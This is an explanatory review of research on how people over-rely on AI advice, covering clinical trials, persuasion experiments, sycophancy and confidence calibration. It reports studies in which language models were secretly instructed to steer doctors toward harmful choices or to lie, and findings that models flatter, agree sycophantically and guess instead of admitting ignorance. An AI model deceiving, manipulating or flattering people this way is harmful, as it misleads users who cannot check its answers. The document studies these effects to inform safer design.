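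Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took thousands of examinations to build. The doctors may have kept the skill but searched less actively because they had got used to waiting for a mark on the screen. That would be easier to reverse. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to randomly assign doctors to several months with or without AI, then test all of them without it more than once.

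Requiring doctors to answer first did not improve accuracy in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment. They suggest it may still help preserve doctors' skills, but their study was too short to test this.

### How much harm at realistic error rates

One objection to the trial in Pakistan is that no hospital would use a system that is wrong half the time. Other experiments have the same problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of the most experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%. The overall harm to patients also depends on how often the advice is wrong and how much it helps doctors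 when it is right.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites medical sources, and could change their own. The researchers planted no errors in CORA's answers, so the wrong ones were the system's own mistakes. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

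The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions and wrong in 92, an error rate of 12.5%. When it was right, doctors corrected 110 mistakes and spoiled 6 right answers, a net gain of 16.1 per 100 decisions. When it was wrong, they gave up 17 right answers, a loss of 18.5 per 100. If p is CORA's error rate, the expected change in correct answers per 100 decisions is:

16.1 × (1 − p) − 18.5 × p

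| CORA's error rate | Gained per 1,000 decisions | Lost per 1,000 decisions | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 153 | 9 | +144 |
| 12.5% (actual) | 141 | 23 | +118 |
| 25% | 121 | 46 | +75 |

The gains and losses balance at an error rate of about 47%. At 50%, the rate in the flawed group in Pakistan, the doctors would have been slightly better off without CORA. The objection is therefore right about the average, because at the error rates of current systems these doctors gain much more than they lose. The 28 points lost on each flawed case in Pakistan also overstate the harm compared with having no AI, because the comparison was with correct advice, so part of the loss was a benefit the doctors didn't receive.

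Models with lower error rates have done less harm in tests that resemble clinical practice. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists worked with an image-reading AI that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. In 12 of those 120, they adopted the wrong prediction to the patient's detriment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics, where researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This suggests that the doctors were not copying its assessments wholesale, although the comparison did not measure how they handled its errors.

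The calculation treats every mistake as equally serious. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the harm from each of the 23 abandoned answers would have to be nearly five times the benefit of each of the 110 corrections for the two to cancel out. That is possible in medicine, where one missed cancer can outweigh several corrected rash diagnoses. The calculation also assumes that doctors are equally vigilant at every error rate. If they check less as a system improves, each remaining error will do more damage.

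Averages also don't show where errors are concentrated. Doctors abandoned a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a cited source supported CORA's wrong one, but in only 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. A system that is wrong 5% of the time overall may be wrong much more often about rare diseases, and the rates in the planted-error trials may be more accurate for those patients.

A realistic error rate also does not protect doctors if someone sets out to mislead them. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), 225 physicians from 42 countries made decisions about neurological intensive care with the help of a model. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to steer each doctor towards correct options in one condition and harmful options in the other. Harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49%,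 and correct ones fell from 83% to 25%. More experienced doctors were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 doctors who made at least one harmful decision with the adversarial model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians in the study suspected that the model was steering them.

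## Chat advisers that are always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people learn to distrust a consistently wrong assistant only if they find out which answers were right. Without that feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time persuaded them about as often as one that had been right every time.

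### Four experiments

Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. One question asked which way a helium balloon moves inside an accelerating car (the answer is forwards). They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie.

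Over the first four conversations, the adviser built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often the participant switched to the adviser's answer.

Experiment 1 tested whether people learn from feedback by showing 123 psychology students at a US university the correct answer after each conversation. Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the student felt very unsure about, and the adviser was right about half the time.

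Experiment 3, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random, so differences between two separate samples could not explain the result. It also replaced some conversations with a one-line static hint that named "the correct answer" without any argument, to separate the effect of the adviser's record from that of its reasoning. It was harder to persuade students on the fifth question, because they had already answered it correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

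Experiment 4 compared AI advisers with human ones. The researchers recruited 386 American adults online. Of these, 263 received advice and feedback, and the rest gave advice.

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Had been always right | Had been half right | Had been always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
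| 3 | AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | AI hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | AI hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The percentages are the share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question. In Experiment 1, 61% followed an adviser they had just seen get all four previous questions wrong. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched anyway because they were so unsure. In Experiment 3, the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance, so the adviser's bad record made no clear difference.

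The 67% in Experiment 3 also measures overreliance, because these students gave up a correct answer when an adviser that had been right four times was wrong. Without feedback, only 38% did so. Feedback therefore raised overreliance on the good adviser by 29 points and lowered it on the bad one by 27. Averaged over both advisers, overreliance was about 44% with or without feedback.

Students learned from both hints and conversations. When students got feedback, a good record multiplied the odds of success by about eight in conversations and five with hints, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues therefore think students mainly learned whether the adviser's answer was a useful clue, rather than building a relationship with the adviser.

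In Experiment 4, participants chose the adviser's answer 83% of the time across all five questions when the adviser was an AI, compared with 65% when it was a human. These figures include conversations where the adviser and participant agreed from the start. When they disagreed on the first question, the figures were 83% and 50%. The human advisers were ordinary participants, not experts, and many explained even correct answers poorly. One claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Human advisers arguing for the truth made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI, which may be why a good record helped them so little.

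### Why nobody could learn without feedback

Without feedback, people can still check whether an adviser agrees with them on things they know. If someone gets 80% of two-answer questions right, an adviser that is always right will agree with them 80% of the time. One that is always wrong will agree only on the questions they get wrong, which is 20% of the time. Someone who gets half the questions right would see both advisers agree 50% of the time and could not tell them apart.

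The students were in the second position. They got about 49% of the 30 questions right, so the result may not hold in subjects that people know well. The researchers picked the first four discussion questions so that each student had been right on two and the adviser agreed on two, which made agreement useless as a clue.

Students got some information from the arguments alone. In Experiment 3's early conversations without feedback, the adviser won 81% of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But students who had resisted its false claims were no warier of it on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

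Even people who reached that conclusion did not always act on it. Students in Experiment 1 rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but most still took its final piece of advice.

### Why reliance started high

People relied on the AI from the first conversation, and its mistakes reduced that reliance. The researchers had expected advisers to earn trust gradually. In Experiment 1, people sided with the always-wrong adviser in 56% of disagreements on the first question and 35% on the fourth. In Experiment 4, they sided with the always-right AI in 83% of disagreements on the first question and 90% on the fifth, an increase that could be due to chance.

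The 83% starting point may be too high, because the AI was arguing for the truth on most of those first questions. A fairer comparison, which the researchers added after seeing the data, shows a rise from 74% to 90%. A good record may therefore add to reliance that is already high.

Algorithm appreciation, the tendency to favour advice because it comes from a machine, does not explain much of this. The hints in Experiment 3 were labelled "The LLM Assistant says", yet students who disagreed with the first hint followed it only about 30% of the time. When advisers could argue, participants followed them in 61% to 74% of first disagreements. An argument can persuade people before the adviser has earned a reputation, especially if they don't know enough to find the flaw.

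### What persuades, and who resists

People were easier to persuade when they were less confident. Among participants whose first answer was correct, Jones and colleagues estimate that a wrong AI adviser would persuade 82% of those who were 50% confident and 60% of those who were 90% confident. Arguments for true and false answers worked about equally well on unsure participants, but at 90% confidence, arguments for true answers had an advantage of about 17 points. Confidence is still poor protection, because 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

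The number of claims seems to matter too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how persuasive AI systems and people, including 56 elite competitive debaters, were in text conversations about British policy. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. The AI wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had since received coaching.

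The AI's checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 under those limits. Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded about equally well, and people who heard a larger share of inaccurate ones were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up. (An earlier meta-analysis, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel's *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders, but the results depended heavily on the model, the subject and the form of the conversation.)

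*Just the Facts* (2026) tests this more directly, using dialogues meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. An AI that only gave relevant facts and counterarguments did about as well as one instructed to persuade. Only an AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments did clearly worse. Such dialogues can also increase belief. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), models argued for theories that participants were unsure about.

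Jones and colleagues also labelled the tactics used in their 3,563 conversations. Flattery had the strongest link with success of any tactic they examined. When the AI praised the participant in its first message, its odds of winning were about 2.5 times as high, the difference between a 70% chance and an 85% chance. Misleading statements were also linked with success. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, and an AI may praise people who already seem willing to agree. GPT-5, the adviser in Experiment 4, was still highly persuasive although it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions in the earlier experiments.

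Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, assigned praise at random. Their 407 participants read experts' advice to set aside money for the risks of a fictional flood barrier, then chatted with an assistant that argued against the experts. A warm version of the assistant opened with phrases such as "Great question" and used emojis. Of the four versions, the neutral one without personalised examples was the most persuasive, but in every version most people who had approved the budget changed their minds. "Great question" is weaker praise than telling someone they reason well, so stronger flattery might still have an effect.

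People who enjoy effortful thinking, who also benefited most from cognitive forcing, resisted the advisers best in Jones and colleagues' experiments. The effect was modest, about four percentage points for each standard deviation on the scale measuring this trait. People who rated themselves more expert in a subject gave more accurate first answers but were no harder to talk out of them.

### Assistants that agree too much

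Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In its live experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

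They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The 2025 preprint of the same title reports that they rated the model's quality 9% higher. In a separate experiment with written scenarios, a friendly, human-like tone did not change how right people felt they were. This fits the result from Yazan and colleagues and suggests that agreement matters more than tone.

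People seem to notice when a chatbot agrees with them less than usual, but not when it agrees more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions and tested how often its answers were accurate when a simulated user kept challenging them. The version told to put accuracy first scored 81.9%, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most sycophantic 8.7%. In studies with about 400 people, users rated the accurate version less trustworthy than the ordinary one and less satisfying than all the others. Making the ordinary version more sycophantic did not raise its ratings. But those users were discussing policy opinions or improving emails, so the ratings do not show that they preferred wrong factual answers.

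People who get no feedback can only judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them, and sycophancy makes that check unreliable. If someone is right 80% of the time, a perfect adviser would agree with them 80% of the time and a completely sycophantic one would always agree. The sycophantic one would look better, although it repeats all of the user's mistakes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests by Wang and colleagues in which models endorsed a wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average after a user stated it.

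Some people may choose such an assistant for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found in five studies with 3,075 participants that most people offered a choice of styles preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

### How far the findings carry

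Jones and colleagues chose hard questions. In a trial run, 90 students averaged 47% correct, slightly worse than guessing. The finding about missing feedback comes entirely from students at one university, because all the older adults in Experiment 4 received feedback. Participants weren't paid for correct answers, and each had only five conversations, in a single sitting.

The advisers' errors were deliberate, but people also follow the mistakes an ordinary assistant makes by accident. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model got 76 of them wrong, and people who saw its output adopted its wrong answers more often than not, even though human judgment was most needed on these questions.

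The changes of mind may not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters less for advice that people act on immediately.

Outside an experiment, a persuasive chatbot also has to get people talking about its subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use in their daily lives. For some, it secretly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for people who had one openly persuasive conversation.

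Four in ten people who used the covert chatbot never saw it mention basic income. If it affected only those who did, it moved them by about 0.057, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. This is reassuring about hidden political campaigns, but less so about advice, because people who want advice bring up the subject themselves.

Most importantly, the always-wrong adviser is a poor model of the danger because real assistants are usually right. Suppose an assistant gets 95% of answers right in a subject where a user alone would get only half right. A user who always follows it will be right 95% of the time, so it is sensible to rely on it heavily at first. The adviser that was right four times and then wrong is more realistic, and it fooled 67% of students when they had feedback.

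Rare errors are also hard to learn from. With a 5% error rate, 36% of users would see no mistake in 20 questions even if they found out the correct answer every time. If they found it out only one time in ten, 90% would see none. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found that people do use an AI less when they see more errors. Its 577 participants worked with an AI that made diagrams and was wrong 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

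### Which tasks show people the answer

How quickly people can learn depends on the task.

| Task | What the user finds out | When |
|---|---|---|
| Making a diagram | Whether it shows what they asked for | Immediately |
| Writing code | Whether it runs and passes tests, but not whether it has hidden flaws | Minutes |
| Repairing an appliance | Whether it works again | Hours |
| Applying for a job | Whether they got it, but not whether the advice made the difference | Weeks |
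| Planning a diet or investments | A result with many other possible causes | Months or years |
| Summarising a long report | Nothing, unless they read the report | Often never |
| Judging a personal or political dispute | Usually no agreed answer | Often never |

People often ask for the kinds of advice in the lower half of the table because they can't judge the answers themselves. They therefore have the least chance to notice bad advice in the areas where it could mislead them longest. Experience with the upper half may not help, since an assistant that writes good code can still give poor investment advice.

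A general warning may not make up for a lack of feedback. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some benefit from warning people before they talk to a persuasive model. But in *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. Jones and colleagues warned participants that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically, but 89% of the students in Experiment 2 still followed the adviser that had been wrong four times.

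Users can get some feedback by checking a few randomly chosen answers. Five checks have a 97% chance of catching at least one error from an assistant that is wrong half the time, but only a 23% chance if it is wrong 5% of the time. Reaching 95% in the second case takes 59 checks. Few individuals would do that many, but an office of 60 people could if each did one and they shared the results.

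## Confidence scores and explanations shown beside an answer

Users would have less to check if they knew which of an assistant's answers were most likely to be wrong. Developers can try to help by showing a confidence score, such as "90%", beside each answer, or by adding an explanation or a notice about the system's limitations. A score is useful only if it matches how often the system is right and if people interpret it correctly.

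### Measuring calibration

When a calibrated model reports 90% confidence, it is right about 90% of the time. The usual measure of how far a model departs from this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. If bin b holds n of the N answers, then:

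ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer, c, and the outcome, y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

A perfect score is 0 on both measures. For example, a model might answer 100 questions, reporting 90% confidence in 60 answers, of which 45 are right, and 60% confidence in the other 40, of which 24 are right. Accuracy is 75% in the first bin, 15 points below the stated confidence, and 60% in the second, which matches the stated confidence. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

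To calculate the Brier score, each right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, they add 0.16 and 0.36. Dividing the total by the 100 answers gives (45 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 24 × 0.16 + 16 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.222. The 15 wrong answers at 90% account for more than half of this score.

Even an error of 0.09 can leave a user worse off than having no AI. Suppose someone would get 80% of these questions right in each bin on their own. They follow the model only when it reports 90% confidence, which seems sensible because 90 is more than 80. They get 45 of those 60 questions right and 32 of the other 40, so they score 77% overall.

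If the model reported 75% instead of 90%, its ECE would be 0, but the user would ignore it and be back at 80%. To gain anything from the model, they need a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones, a property researchers call discrimination. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

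The models in the table all get 69 of the 100 questions right. The user follows a model only when its confidence is above 80%.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | User's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 | 77% |
| Reports 75% instead of 90% | 0 | 0.209 | 0.58 | 80% |
| Reports 69% for every answer | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 | 80% |
| Reports 95% for 60 answers (57 right) and 30% for 40 (12 right) | 0 | 0.113 | 0.86 | 89% |

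The model that always reports 69% confidence is perfectly calibrated and has a better Brier score than the original, but its scores cannot help users choose between answers. Only the last model raises the user's accuracy.

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then picking one. If it gives the letter B a probability of 0.9 on a multiple-choice question, researchers can treat that as 90% confidence in B. Confidence is harder to measure for longer answers because the same answer can be worded in many ways. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.3 and "Lyon" 0.2, the first two add up to 80% confidence that the answer is Paris, even though the exact wording "Paris" has only 50%.

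Researchers can also ask a model the same question repeatedly and see how far the answers agree. Semantic entropy, a method that Farquhar and colleagues tested in 2024, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. If seven of ten answers give the year 1912, two give 1913 and one gives 1921, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. If all ten agreed, it would be 0 even if they were wrong, so the method cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

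The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how confident it is, as the researchers did for the traffic light in the second Pakistani trial. The model generates this number as text, so the score may not match its token probabilities. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) warns of overconfidence, especially when a prompt gives the model the role of an expert.

Training can distort confidence however researchers measure it. A model first learns to predict text, which encourages calibration because the model is penalised heavily for being confident in the wrong token. Later training rewards answers that people prefer or that score well on tests, neither of which requires accurate confidence. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was less well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this later training.

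Tests often encourage guessing too. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced a test that penalises wrong answers, argues that scoring without such a penalty reinforces overconfidence. If a wrong answer loses a point and "I don't know" still scores zero, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) points on average, so guessing raises the average score only when p is above 50%.

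### What recent models can and cannot tell users

Calibration has improved in recent models, but discrimination has improved less consistently. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. These agents use software tools to take actions over several steps. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its own confidence. On 26 customer-service tasks, calibration and discrimination generally improved in newer models. On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, discrimination did not noticeably improve and got worse in some of the newest models.

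Mistakes in a test can also make a model look overconfident. The customer-service test originally had 50 tasks, but 24 contained errors, such as a wrong answer key. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, calibration improved for most agents, because confident, correct answers were no longer marked wrong.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) illustrates what happens when confidence scores only weakly separate right answers from wrong ones. In its example, a well-calibrated model is wrong 25% of the time and withholds the answers in which it has low confidence. To reduce the error rate to 5%, it must withhold more than half of its right answers, so a user who asks 100 questions would receive fewer than 40 answers. The paper also reports that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 in Farquhar and colleagues' tests, well above chance but far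 from perfect.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a separate measure called the hallucination rate. It estimates how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it did not know. The test behind it, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and calculates:

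Hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The results for leading models in autumn 2026 varied widely. "Effort" is a setting for how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
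| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The OpenAI figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the Claude figure comes from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the 11% for Carbon. At medium effort, Carbon's rate was 4%, so the rate may depend on the effort setting as well as the model.

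Developers can reduce guessing without making a model less knowledgeable. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a guessing rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 59%, but this does not necessarily mean that guessing has increased again, because Artificial Analysis updated the test in October and removed questions that had become too easy.

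A low hallucination rate does not mean that a model's answers are usually right. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right, answers 12 wrongly and declines eight. Its rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. A second model gets 20 right, answers eight wrongly and declines 72, so its rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. But only 13% of the answers the first model gives are wrong (12 of 92), compared with 29% for the second (8 of 28). This pattern is plausible. In Artificial Analysis's results, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had one of the lowest hallucination rates, at 8%, while Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate, answering 79% of the questions correctly.

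The rate does not measure calibration either, because its formula does not use confidence scores. The model in the invented example answered all 100 questions and got 31 wrong, so its hallucination rate is 100%. Correcting its 90% scores to 75% would reduce its ECE to 0 but leave the hallucination rate unchanged. A model could also decline most hard questions and still be far too confident in the answers it gave. The rate also misses lucky guesses, which count as correct answers.

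### Learning to correct a misleading score

People often take confidence scores at face value, trusting an answer when the score is high and rejecting it when the score is low. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people could learn from experience to correct for scores that were too high, too low or backwards.

They recruited 200 adults online for a task that took about nine minutes. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer, earning one cent for each correct judgement.

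The dots were a cover story, with equal numbers of each colour, and the researchers had decided in advance that the AI would be "right" half the time. Participants could therefore do better than guessing only by learning how the AI's scores related to its accuracy. Each person saw one of four patterns in that relationship.

| Scores | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
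|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

The overconfident scores misled participants less over time. They accepted 62% of that AI's wrong answers as correct in the first ten rounds, but only 19% in the last ten. By then they also recognised 92% of its right answers, so they had not become suspicious of everything.

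Reversed scores were much harder. Average accuracy reached 69%, but 44% of the participants in this group did not learn the pattern, which Li and Steyvers defined as failing to exceed 60% accuracy over the last 20 rounds. Fewer than 15% failed to learn in the other groups. Those who failed on reversed scores seem to have stopped paying attention to the scores instead of interpreting them in reverse.

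Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model. It works in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the person's estimate that the AI is right, then:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's baseline trust, and w is how strongly they respond to the score. After each round, the person compares v with the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts b and w in proportion to the difference.

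Participants began with an average b of about 0.6 and w of 0.69, so they treated a score of 90% as an 89% chance of being right. If the AI then gives a wrong answer with a score of 90%, the learning rates Li and Steyvers estimated for the overconfident group imply that b falls to 0.19 and w to 0.59. The person would then treat the next score of 90% as only an 82% chance. A correct answer at 90% would have changed the person's estimate much less, because they already expected it. By round 50, participants in this group treated a score of 50% as only about a 13% chance.

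These results are encouraging, but the experiment made learning unusually easy. The scores were so informative that someone who knew the pattern could have told right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time, which corresponds to an AUROC above 0.99. Real scores are much less informative. With an AUROC of 0.79 and an AI that is right half the time, even a perfect learner would judge only about 72% of answers correctly, assuming that the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

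The learning also depended on feedback. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that it would be harder if people found out the answer later or never. Jones and colleagues' participants were in that position when they kept following an adviser that was always wrong. There were also many mistakes to learn from, about 25 in 50 rounds.

Even with feedback, people take time to notice ordinary overconfidence. Someone who checks 20 of the answers marked 90% in the invented example would find two mistakes on average if the scores were accurate, and five at the model's true accuracy of 75%. Five or more mistakes would be good evidence of overconfidence, because a model with accurate scores would make that many only 4% of the time. But the model in the example would make that many in only 59% of such checks.

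Li and Steyvers suggest that if people can learn to correct scores, designers may be able to tolerate some miscalibration. This seems risky for systems that change often. A user who has learned to discount an overconfident model's scores will rely too little on a better-calibrated replacement, at least until they adjust. Correcting the scores before users see them avoids that problem and also protects users who haven't yet learned to correct them.

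### What readers infer from the wording

Most chatbots show no confidence score, so readers judge confidence from the prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers and colleagues studied how well readers do this. Participants read models' answers and explanations, then estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence.

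People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident but did not make the answers more accurate. The models' internal confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than people's estimates did, so the explanations left out useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how certain the explanations sounded. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, with uncertain language for low confidence and firm language for high confidence, people's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This held for all three models, although people's estimates generally remained less well calibrated than the models' own confidence.

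This remedy would be easy to add to a chatbot because readers would not have to interpret a number. But Steyvers and colleagues applied the matching rule to responses they had already collected, so they did not test how people would react to an assistant that always followed it. The wording would also repeat any error in the underlying confidence. The model in the invented example would sound sure of 60 answers, and 15 of them would be wrong.

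### Explanations

An explanation could help in a different way, by letting users judge the reasoning themselves. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with a total of 19,774 participants. They concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often do not improve decisions or reduce automation bias.

In one study in the review, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave radiologists heatmaps showing which parts of a mammogram the AI had based its suggestion on. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended to encourage overdiagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

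Changing how much detail an explanation gives does not reliably prevent overreliance. Cecil and colleagues found that complex explanations demanded too much mental effort, while Jacobs and colleagues found that very simple ones left people most vulnerable to wrong advice. Naiseh and colleagues tried several formats, and none significantly improved people's ability to spot wrong recommendations. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, showing the AI's uncertainty did less to reduce overreliance than cognitive forcing did.

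The likelihood ratio used earlier for cloned voices helps explain these failures. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and its explanations seem convincing for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation then raises the chance that the answer is right only from 80% to about 82%. If the user could spot the flaws in most explanations for wrong answers, so that only 30% of them seemed convincing, the chance would rise to about 92%. An explanation is therefore most useful when the user has the knowledge or time to find its flaws, or when it points to something easy to check, such as a line in a document.

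Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. Explanations made people more confident in themselves but did not remove this effect of first impressions.

Romeo and Conti describe the studies individually and do not calculate an average effect, so their review cannot show how much explanations help or harm. They also excluded studies of trust calibration that did not address automation bias, so they may have missed some successes. Still, several of the studies they reviewed tested explanations on cases where the AI was wrong, which is when a safeguard is needed.

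### Stated limitations

Telling people in advance about a system's weaknesses has had only a small effect. In Ventura and colleagues' skin-lesion experiment, each assessment came with a melanoma score, a heatmap and a reliability score. The reliability score showed how closely the photograph resembled the AI's training data, so users should be cautious when it was low, even if the melanoma score looked decisive. In one case, the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 but the reliability score was only 11.

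Before they began, one group of participants saw examples of confident predictions, one saw unconfident ones, one saw both, and one saw none. A fifth group saw both and also got the warning about blurred or rotated photographs. The confidence of the examples did not affect trust or calibration.

The warning about limitations had an inconsistent effect. The researchers compared participants' trust with six measures of the AI's performance, such as its accuracy and the share of melanomas it caught. Only three of the six comparisons showed a significant difference between the group that received the warning and the group that saw no examples. A general questionnaire about trust in the system showed no difference once the researchers accounted for how trusting people were to begin with.

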